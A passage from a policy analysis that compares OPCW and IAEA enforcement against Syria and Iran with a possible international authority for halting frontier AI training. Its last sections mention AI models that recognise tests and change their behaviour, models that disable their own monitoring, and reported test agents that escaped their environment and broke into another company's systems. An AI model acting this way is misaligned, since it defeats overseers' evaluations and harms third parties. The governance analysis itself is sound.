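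The members could also have recommended collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but did not. They had Arias send copies of the decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but did not invoke the Convention's clause on cases of particular gravity.

Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021) reports that Syria's representative, Rania Al-Rifai, called the decision a show of support for terrorists. Her government completed none of the three measures before it fell in December 2024, and 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about its declaration were still open. The suspension does not explain why the attacks ended, because the most recent attack the team has attributed to Syria took place in April 2018, two years before the Council set its deadline.

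### The Security Council and national sanctions

In resolution 2118 of September 2013, the Security Council decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it order sanctions or force, if Syria failed to comply with the resolution or if anyone used chemical weapons there. But imposing them required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have sanctioned Syrians over chlorine attacks that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had attributed to the government.

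The Council imposed no sanctions for chemical attacks after 2018 either. According to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*, published in April 2021, referring the case to the Council would achieve little because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. The UN reported that at a Security Council meeting soon after the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, a UN disarmament official could do little more than urge Damascus to cooperate. The OPCW Secretariat kept sending the Council monthly reports on Syria, and by May 2026 it had sent 152.

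Governments that wanted penalties imposed their own sanctions. In April 2017 the United States sanctioned 271 employees of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state agency that ran the country's chemical weapons programme. France froze the assets of about two dozen people and companies in January 2018, and a year later the European Union put the research centre on a new sanctions list for chemical weapons.

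The American sanctions came less than three weeks after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and six months before the Mechanism named Syria as responsible. The United States relied on its own intelligence, so it did not need an international finding. Such findings probably mattered more to governments that had no intelligence services in Syria, or that did not want to rely on American claims after the false ones about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

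The effect of these penalties is hard to separate from that of the much broader sanctions Western states had imposed over the civil war. Together they did enormous economic damage, but Assad's government still did not complete the declaration.

### A new government opens the sites

In February 2025, Syria's new authorities accepted all of the OPCW's mandates, including the mandate to identify who had used chemical weapons, which Assad's government had refused to recognise. Inspectors began visiting sites the following month. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

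The Executive Council adjusted its rules to help Syria's new government. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), adopted on 8 October 2025, allows Syria in exceptional cases to destroy weapons where it finds them, under a plan agreed with the Secretariat and without waiting for the Council's approval. The Council also renamed its standing agenda item to refer to the "Assad-Era" programme, and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if progress continued.

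The early results were mixed. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples from decaying buried barrels. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the Secretariat, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026, threats to several locations in Syria forced OPCW staff to leave for some weeks.

A team visiting undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria made the main discovery in May. It found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities arrested 18 people over their alleged roles in the chemical weapons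 programme.

On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to include newly found munitions, materials and sites. In August it destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs while OPCW inspectors verified the work. According to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. The bombs were probably empty, because the destruction plan the Council approved in July covered "Category 3" weapons, the Convention's term for unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons. In early November inspectors found more equipment that they believe the old government used to make or deliver chemical weapons.

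### How Syria got its rights back

In 2021 the Conference had decided that Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. The new government could not do this quickly, because many of the people who knew where the weapons were had fled or had good reason to keep quiet, and the records were incomplete.

The members therefore changed the condition. On 28 November 2025 the Conference adopted decision C-30/DEC.8, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). It let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026 in decision EC-112/DEC.7, which Qatar had proposed with 66 co-sponsors.

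Syria was still far from meeting the original condition. In late May, Arias had reported that it had not completed any of the three measures. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the same 19 questions about its declaration were still open on 29 June. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that the OPCW explained the decision to restore Syria's voting rights by a "significant change in circumstances", pointing to the amended declaration and Syria's help with inspections.

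Suspending Syria's vote had given the members hardly any leverage over Assad, and the new government was already cooperating without it. The members therefore gave up little by restoring the vote, though one could object that they did so too early, with 75 cylinders missing and most of the suspected sites unvisited. The Convention also permits a suspension only until a state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations. This test is looser than the one the Conference set in 2021, and Syria arguably met it by opening its sites and amending its declaration.

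The decision also compares well with the IAEA Board's decision in December 2015 to close its Iran inquiry, when the Board gave up a way to pursue what Iran had not explained. The OPCW's members restored Syria's vote but kept the 19 questions open, and investigations into past attacks continue.

The members wrote in the November 2025 decision that it "does not create any precedent for the future", but other states may still cite it. The Conference replaced "all of these measures" with "any progress" in one short paragraph. If states could relax the terms for ending an AI halt in the same way, those terms would last only as long as enough governments wanted to keep them.

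### What the discoveries prove

Since 2014 the Secretariat had said that it could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, while Syria insisted that it had given up its weapons. The bombs and rockets found in 2026, which Assad's government never declared, are direct evidence that the Secretariat was right to doubt the declaration. Arias said in May that the discovery confirmed that the former government had "withheld information". The finds do not show how much more it hid, because inspectors had visited only a fraction of the suspected sites.

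The bombs and rockets are less direct evidence about particular attacks. The aerial bombs are of the same type as those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets match those that carried sarin into Ghouta in 2013. These matches show that the Syrian government had the means to carry out the attacks. To show that it did, investigators still need evidence about each attack, such as flight records, orders, witness accounts or chemical analysis of samples from the crater.

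The bombs are stronger evidence of government responsibility than the rockets. A bomb designed for an aircraft is of little use to a group without an air force, so finding this type in secret government stores fits well with the team's conclusion that Syrian jets bombed Ltamenah. Rebels could in principle have captured ground-launched rockets and fired them, though the find makes it harder to argue that they built the Ghouta rockets themselves.

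Neither type of munition is much evidence about the chlorine attacks on Douma, Saraqib and Kafr Zeita, where the weapon was an industrial gas cylinder. The findings on those attacks still depend on the evidence the team collected for each one. Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June 2026, and these may eventually provide links to particular attacks. The weapons may also provide links, if inspectors take samples and record markings before Syria destroys them. The Council made preserving such evidence a condition of fast destruction.

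Russia and China have accepted the discoveries of weapons more readily than the findings about attacks. In September 2026 both commended Syria's progress in destroying the weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. But in June, when the Security Council discussed the new finds, China's representative complained that some OPCW accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, as Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026) reports. The two governments may find it easier to support destroying a fallen government's weapons than to accept a procedure that investigators could later use against an ally.

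Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the conflict research organisation International Crisis Group, told Arab News that ten years of "red lines, sanctions and strikes" had failed to uncover the weapons, but that a change of government had succeeded. He thinks the new government treats cooperation as a way to get sanctions relief and international acceptance. The timing supports him on the hidden weapons, though the American threat of force in 2013 helped get Syria to surrender the stockpile it declared. His point about sanctions relief needs qualifying, because the European Union and the United States had lifted most of their economic sanctions by mid-2025, well before the main discovery. Syria still had things to gain in 2026. Newsday reported that the day before Syria regained its vote, Washington announced it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

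The earlier findings were still useful after Assad fell. The Secretariat had recorded gaps in Syria's declaration for a decade, so its inspectors arrived in 2025 with a list of questions and suspected sites. Without that work, the new government would have known much less about where to look.

### Why the OPCW has named no one in Ukraine

The OPCW's handling of allegations in Ukraine shows how narrow its power to assign blame is. Ukraine and several Western governments accuse Russia of using chemical agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies it and accuses Ukraine in turn. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW sent experts there in 2024 and 2025. Its designated laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line, including a grenade and soil from a trench. The Convention lets police use tear gas to control riots but forbids its use as a method of warfare.

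The laboratory results show that the samples contained CS, and its presence in a front-line trench strongly suggests a breach. They do not confirm the more serious allegation, by the United States and others, that Russia has also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW did not say who had used the CS because it had no mandate to find out.

Director-General Arias explained the limit on his mandate to the Conference in November 2025, in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). The June 2018 decision ordered the Secretariat to identify perpetrators in Syria "and only" there. In a later paragraph, the members endorsed the idea of "universal attribution", but Arias read this as a principle that did not authorise him to set up a team for any other country. He said the Conference would never have agreed to that in 2018.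 Members would have to decide on each new country case by case.

His reading is cautious but fits the text, which is worded as an order for Syria and only as encouragement for the rest of the world. It also leaves the choice with governments. The members could vote in the Conference to create a team for Ukraine, as they did for Syria, but had not done so by the time Arias spoke. Some of the states that voted to investigate Syria may be less willing to confront Russia.

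Ukraine can also investigate itself and ask the OPCW for technical support. Arias argued that the Secretariat's participation would give such a report more credibility. The Secretariat would help with the laboratory work, but Ukraine would still decide who was responsible while at war with the country it accuses.

An AI treaty would create the same problem if it gave its technical body powers only over particular countries or companies. If a dangerous training run began somewhere else, states would have to negotiate a new mandate while the run continued.

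Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023 and left when its term ended the following May. It is still a member of the OPCW, despite some accounts that say it lost its seat on the organization itself. It can vote in the Conference and stand for the Council again, two of the rights that Syria lost in 2021. The Conference suspended Syria after a finding, a set of demands and a missed deadline, whereas the vote on Russia's Council seat required no finding about its conduct in Ukraine.

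## Can action be made to follow a finding automatically?

A treaty or resolution can make a legal consequence automatic, but it cannot make states carry it out. Three designs were meant to keep states from blocking a response by failing to agree on one. Under the first, UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, which have treated them as void since. The other two have had less effect. As far as is publicly known, no state has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections, which are hard to stop. The Security Council has never adopted Pierre Goldschmidt's proposal for measures that would follow any IAEA determination of non-compliance.

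### An inspection that only a large majority can stop

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty.

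The Council can call off the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote for that, so 11 members can keep it going by abstaining or staying away. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither may vote but both still count towards the 41, so nine other members are enough to keep the inspection going. Abstentions therefore help the accuser, whereas in an ordinary Council vote they help the accused.

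Findlay calls this a "red-light" procedure. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, has a "green-light" procedure. Staff may start preparing as soon as a state requests an inspection, but they cannot inspect until the treaty's council votes in favour.

The accused state must let the team in, and gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can shield sensitive installations unrelated to chemical weapons. Only the inspection is automatic. After the inspectors report, the Council still needs 28 votes to find non-compliance.

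### Why no state has asked for one

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research and advocacy group, was still urging members to "establish a precedent" for using the procedure.

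Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so their reasons must be inferred mostly from the rules. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because a guilty state used the notice period to clean up, that state can claim that they cleared it. The Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. Any state that demands access to a rival's military sites has to expect a similar demand in return.

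In Syria, states had another reason not to request a challenge inspection. The Fact-Finding Mission was already working there with the government's agreement, and a challenge inspection would have needed the same government to let inspectors in. Votes were probably not the obstacle, since only three Council members opposed the July 2020 decision on Syria, far fewer than the 31 needed to block a challenge inspection.

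The IAEA's experience is similar. Its Director General can ask for a special inspection without any vote, but Findlay counted only two cases by 2020. Romania invited the inspectors, and North Korea refused to admit them. So even without a vote, somebody still has to request the inspection and the accused state has to comply.

### How resolution 2231 reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from UN sanctions, and Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without Russian or Chinese consent. Under ordinary rules they could not, because a new sanctions resolution needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to restore the sanctions.

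The procedure, usually called "snapback", is in paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces in full:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president has to.
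3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, all six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again after the thirtieth day.

| | Ordinary vote to restore sanctions | Vote under resolution 2231 to keep them lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia votes no | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| The United States votes no | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| No veto, but only eight votes in favour | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
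| Nine or more in favour, no veto | Sanctions return | Sanctions stay lifted |

Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*). Iran's friends could no longer protect it by voting no, and any permanent member that opposed Iran could bring the sanctions back. Under the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, by contrast, a single veto cancels a pause.

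The idea had some precedent. Sievers and Daws note that some of the Council's sanctions committees had occasionally used "negative consensus", adopting a decision unless every member rejected it.

However, an IAEA finding does not trigger the procedure. The Director General reports on Iran's conduct, but a government decides whether that conduct is serious enough and whether to notify the Council. The procedure is therefore an automatic response to a government's accusation, and that government can stop it by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved.

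Russia and China gave up a lot of power by voting for the resolution in 2015, but it covered only one country and sanctions that both had already voted for, and it was due to expire after ten years. Both could also use the trigger themselves, though it is unclear how much that mattered to them.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but on 20 August 2020 it notified the Security Council of Iran's non-performance. The dispute was over whether the United States still counted as a "participant State".

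The United States based its case on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which names it as one of the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA stands for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal name). Nothing in the resolution removes a state from that list. The Europeans replied that a country that had withdrawn from the deal could not be a participant in it. Both readings are possible, but the European one is closer to the normal meaning of "participant", and it would be odd if a state could repudiate an agreement and keep its strongest remedy.

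Thirteen of the 15 Council members rejected the notification. Indonesia, then the Council's president, declined to put a resolution to the vote. The United States argued that this made no difference, because the sanctions would return if the Council adopted no resolution. In September it announced that the sanctions were back in force. Hardly any other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

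The drafters removed the need to agree on sanctions, but they gave nobody the job of deciding whether someone had validly started the countdown, so that question still required agreement. Findlay, writing in 2020, used the episode as an example of automatic action that had not worked well.

### The European notification of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. They notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 and offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed co-operation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks.

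On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the opposition of three permanent members. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the relief by six months failed by the same vote (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the sanctions returned.

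Russia argued that the Europeans had no right to use the procedure because they were "chronic violators" of the deal themselves. Britain answered that the resolution required only a participant's notification. The resolution's text supports Britain, because paragraph 11 doesn't require the accuser to have kept its own promises, and paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to try the deal's dispute procedure first. Russia's complaint about European conduct might be fair, but it isn't a reason the countdown could not start.

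RFE/RL (2025) reported that Dmitry Polyansky, a Russian diplomat, nevertheless denied that any snapback had happened or ever would. China also contested the Europeans' standing.

### Sanctions in law and in practice

Most Security Council members accept that the UN sanctions on Iran are legally back in force, and the UN Secretary-General acknowledged their return. The European Union reinstated its own sanctions within days. Iran's opponents also gained a lasting advantage, because lifting the UN sanctions again would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

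Restoring the resolutions does not ensure that they are enforced. They provide for a committee of Council members and an independent panel of experts to report on breaches. Members must approve the experts by consensus, so Russia and China could keep the panel empty. In April 2026 they rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee also has no chair.

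Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the subject. In March 2026 Russia challenged the agenda of a meeting on the committee's work, but the vote was procedural, so the veto did not apply and Russia lost 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Extending the panel's mandate was a substantive decision, so the two countries could veto it. They did so in September, ending a panel that had gone a year without members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). According to Anadolu, the American delegation said it would now concentrate on getting a chair appointed and updating the list.

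Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. Snapback failed that test because Resolution 2231 reversed the veto only for the decision to restore sanctions. The ordinary rules still applied to the appointments and renewals needed to police them.

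Even a working panel could only have reported breaches, and no voting rule can make a permanent member obey a resolution it does not recognize. A US government editorial published by VOA accuses Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, violating resolution 1929. If this is true, Russia broke an arms embargo that it voted for in 2010 and now considers void. According to Massoud, Nebenzia told the Council in September 2026 that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances".

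### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to settle its first response before there was a culprit. In January 2006, a few weeks before the Board reported Iran, the Carnegie Endowment (2006) announced his proposal for a binding resolution that would automatically authorise three steps against any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, set out a later version. The state would have to:

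- give inspectors wider access than even the Additional Protocol allows, including to military sites;
- suspend all work on the nuclear fuel cycle until the agency could conclude that it had no undeclared material or activities;
- accept safeguards on each nuclear facility that would continue if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was doing this, the Council would meet at once to adopt sanctions. It would decide their severity then, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes. So only the inspections and the freeze would be automatic, and sanctions would need an ordinary vote. Goldschmidt writes that the Council would "automatically adopt" a resolution on the particular state, but he does not explain what happens if a permanent member votes against it. For the duties to apply automatically, the standing resolution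 would have to impose them itself.

His case for it is mainly about lost time. In November 2003 Iran had no working uranium conversion plant, no working enrichment plant at Natanz, and had not started building its reactor at Arak. By early 2006 its programme had advanced too far for anyone to force it back. The delay was even worse with North Korea, which the Board reported in 1993 but the Council first sanctioned in October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon.

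Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, gave the most direct explanation of why the Security Council's permanent members would refuse an automatic rule. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009), he found no convincing legal reason why the Council could not bind states in advance. The difficulty was political, because the IAEA Board would then make the real decision. Any of the five permanent members can normally veto a measure, but under an automatic rule the measure would take effect unless all five tolerated stopping it.

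Findlay reports a second objection, that every case is different and diplomats need room to settle each one before positions harden. This objection has so far prevailed. It is a reasonable argument against fixed punishments but a weaker one against extra inspections, which would help in almost any case.

Resolution 2231 shows that the permanent members will sometimes give up the protection of the veto, but in that case they let only the deal's participants start the process. Goldschmidt would give that decision to a 35-member Board voting by simple majority, and his resolution would apply to every future case, including those involving the permanent members' allies. The United States lobbied against even reporting South Korea in 2004, so it seems very unlikely to accept an automatic freeze on South Korea's nuclear industry.

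Ford describes a much harsher timetable proposed by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official. The Council would make its demand in week one, halt all trade with the state in week three and take military action in week nine. Ford thought only modest measures like Goldschmidt's had any chance, and he was "not exactly holding [his] breath" even for those.

### Do automatic consequences delay findings?

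Findlay warns that automatic penalties "may make States hesitate to 'convict'". The IAEA's record partly tests this warning, because the agency's Statute obliges its Board to report a state once it finds non-compliance. In February 1993 the Board gave North Korea a last chance and left the word "non-compliance" out of its resolution to avoid escalating the dispute. It found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. With Iran, the Board avoided the word for 22 months.

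Ford, who attended Board meetings on Iran from 2003, cites this delay as an argument against automatic measures. If members argued for years over a duty to inform the Security Council, they would presumably argue harder over a finding that imposed penalties. Ford is partisan and accuses ElBaradei of shielding Iran, but the delay is beyond dispute. India also said it voted yes in September 2005 because the referral was postponed, which supports his argument.

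But the Board had the same duty over Libya and Syria, and in each case it acted within three weeks of the Director General's report. Its members largely agreed about Libya and could soften that referral, but they acted on Syria despite being badly split. A duty to refer is therefore not enough to cause a long delay. In Iran's case, the Europeans also had negotiations to protect.

Snapback provides stronger evidence, because its consequence was automatic and severe. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In January 2020 the three European governments opened the deal's dispute procedure, which had a 15-day limit, and then extended that limit indefinitely. They waited another five and a half years to notify the Security Council. They had no smaller step available, since all six resolutions would return together, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds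 to stop honoring the deal. They also hoped to revive the agreement, so the severity of the penalty cannot explain the whole delay.

They probably finally acted because the resolution was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. A notification after 18 September would have come too late for the 30 days to run, and they gave theirs three weeks before that deadline.

The OPCW moved much faster on Syria in 2020, when the Executive Council committed in advance to recommending action if Syria missed its deadline. Director-General Fernando Arias had a simple question to answer, and the likely penalty was slight.

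These cases suggest that states hesitate most when the consequence is heavy and they disagree about whether it would help. That favours Goldschmidt's measures over Ramberg's. But even Goldschmidt's might have made the Board hesitate in November 2003, because they would have turned the suspension Iran had just offered voluntarily into a legal duty while Iran was hinting that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

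## How far do these precedents apply to a decision to halt AI training?

The Iran and Syria cases are a good guide to how governments would treat a finding that AI training must stop, but they are much less useful for working out how to reach that finding. In both countries, inspectors established what had already been done, mostly from physical traces. An AI trigger authority would have to predict what a model would become if training continued, using tests that need the developer's help. It might have only weeks to decide, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW took years, and its decision would bind the United States and China.

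### What AI researchers have taken from the two organisations

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that companies build it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it can also show when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

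*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines Iran, Syria and Russia and concludes that the IAEA and OPCW provide valuable verification but that enforcement depends on the great powers. Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but the Convention rules this out. His main conclusion has held up well, since the Security Council imposed no new sanctions after the 2026 referral of Iran. He also suggests that an AI agreement need only last until researchers can build advanced systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. Even ten years looks ambitious given the Iran record, since the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal less than three years after agreeing to it.

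Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in June 2025, while Iran was being bombed. He supports creating such a body and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He argues that the IAEA largely had comparable access and a reputation for neutrality in Iran, and that war broke out anyway. He overstates slightly when he writes that no one really doubted the agency's main conclusions, because Iran insisted that it had declared everything. But he is right that better inspections would not have settled what to do about Iran.

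Iranian dissidents revealed the enrichment facility at Natanz, and the IAEA then needed 15 months to work out what Iran had done. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a more favorable account, crediting the agency with uncovering Iran's enrichment facilities and calling its verification "credible, timely, and independent". *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) more accurately notes that the agency's detection of secret work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers.

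### A forecast instead of a breach

The IAEA's inspectors investigated whether Iran had declared its uranium, and the OPCW's investigated who had dropped a cylinder. Later evidence can confirm findings like these, as the bombs found in Syria in 2026 confirmed old doubts about the country's declaration. A halt would rest on a prediction, for example that three more months of training would produce a model its developer could not shut down. A successful halt would leave that prediction untested. The institute could be proved wrong if someone trained a similar model without trouble, but it could hardly be proved right unless the disaster it was trying to prevent occurred.

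The closest precedent for an AI halt is probably the Security Council's 2006 demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran's safeguards agreement permitted enrichment, but there was a risk that it would lead to a bomb, so the case involved forecasts, as a decision to halt AI training would. A developer told to stop a lawful training run could object, as Iran did, that nobody may forbid what the treaty allows.

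Governments also found the forecasts easiest to dispute. The Board avoided the dispute over Iran's intentions because it only had to find that Iran had broken a rule about declaring material. AI negotiators could copy this by agreeing in advance which test results would require a halt. If states had agreed that training must stop whenever a model disables its own monitoring in more than one per cent of trials, the institute would only have to report that a model did so in four per cent. Governments would still be relying on a forecast, but they would have made it when they chose the threshold, before anyone knew whose model would cross it.

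They might instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to proposing this at a Security Council meeting in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. The institute would then only have to say that it was not convinced. That is easier to defend than a prediction of disaster, but it would also stop more models that are harmless.

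Either rule needs states to agree that the danger is real. Wasil points out that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced states that nuclear weapons were dangerous before the IAEA existed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. This may be true, but it is much harder for states to agree that a particular company's model is too dangerous to finish training.

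### Physical traces and model tests

The IAEA's evidence against Iran included particles of enriched uranium found on surfaces in a workshop. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI assessors have no comparable evidence. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test can show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. Unlike centrifuges, some models can also recognise tests, with an accuracy of up to 80 per cent, and adjust their behaviour.

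The possibility that a model recognizes tests matters more for clearing a model than for stopping one. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have noticed that it was being tested. But if a model repeatedly tries to switch off its monitoring, assessors have seen the dangerous behavior and do not need to prove its absence, though they still have to argue that the model would act the same way outside the test. A trigger authority would therefore probably miss dangerous models more often than it would wrongly flag safe ones. The IAEA has a similar weakness, since it has never been able to rule out undeclared material in Iran by inspecting the material Iran declared.

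AI evidence is better than physical evidence in one respect, which is that it can be preserved and retested. Physical evidence can decay or disappear, like the Douma cylinders. A saved copy of a model does not degrade, and institutes in several countries could each run the same tests on it repeatedly. Being able to retest the crater in this way would have settled much of the Douma dispute. However, such testing is possible only if the developer hands over the copy.

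Access is the bigger weakness at present. Rost notes that Britain's institute tests models before release only if companies agree, and that it cannot compel disclosure or block a release. Anna August, who audits AI systems, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that what outsiders learn about failures "generally depends on the goodwill" of the developers. Her example is OpenAI's test agents, which escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew.

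The IAEA avoids depending on a single source. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. She also looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. She rates a public database of open information on AI models as highly feasible, voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, and a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to achieve for now, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

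With these three tools, an authority could mostly learn who is training what and on which machines, but little about whether the resulting model is dangerous. The nuclear toolkit therefore helps more with checking that a halt is being obeyed than with deciding on one. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Brundage thinks chip supply chains are easier to watch than nuclear ones because so few companies matter, but he expects trouble with what he calls the "last mile", such as checking whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research.

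### National institutes in the role of inspectors

AI safety institutes take instructions from their governments, which IAEA and OPCW staff are forbidden to do. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on the list, so a treaty that relied on these institutes would require it either to accept the judgement of Western countries and their allies or to set up its own institute that those countries trusted.

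The institutes also have weaker foundations than the IAEA and OPCW. Rost points out that a minister created the British one without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The United States withdrew from joint testing commitments with other institutes. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the US Commerce Department's testing centre has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No government could have changed the mandate of the IAEA's secretariat this easily, because many others would have had to agree.

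How much this matters depends on whose model the institute is judging. If the American centre declared an American model too dangerous, foreign governments would have good reason to believe it, because the finding would hurt American industry. If it declared a Chinese model too dangerous, the Chinese government would treat the finding as an attempt to slow down a competitor. The Chinese government would also put little trust in a finding that an American model was safe. National institutes are therefore most credible when they stop companies from their own country, which is also when their governments have the most reason to pressure them.

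An international staff would remove part of this problem but would be hard to recruit. In 2019, the OPCW's attribution team took nobody from the Security Council's permanent members. An AI body that did the same would exclude citizens of the countries where most frontier developers are based. Pay is another obstacle. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years.

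### Binding the United States and China

Iran and Syria needed Russia and China to protect them in the Security Council, whereas the United States and China can protect themselves with their own vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* concludes from the nuclear record that AI governance needs a way to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an escalation ladder of compulsory corrections, loss of certification, and finally referral to an enforcement body, modelled on the IAEA Board's power to report a state. But the Iran case stalled at that last step in 2026, even though Iran had no veto of its own.

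A more fundamental difference is which countries the rules restrict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being and restricted everyone else. A halt on frontier training would restrict the leaders first and might barely affect a country whose best models were two years behind. The great powers had an interest in the nuclear rules because those rules preserved their advantage. To support a halt on AI training, they would have to fear the technology more than they fear each other.

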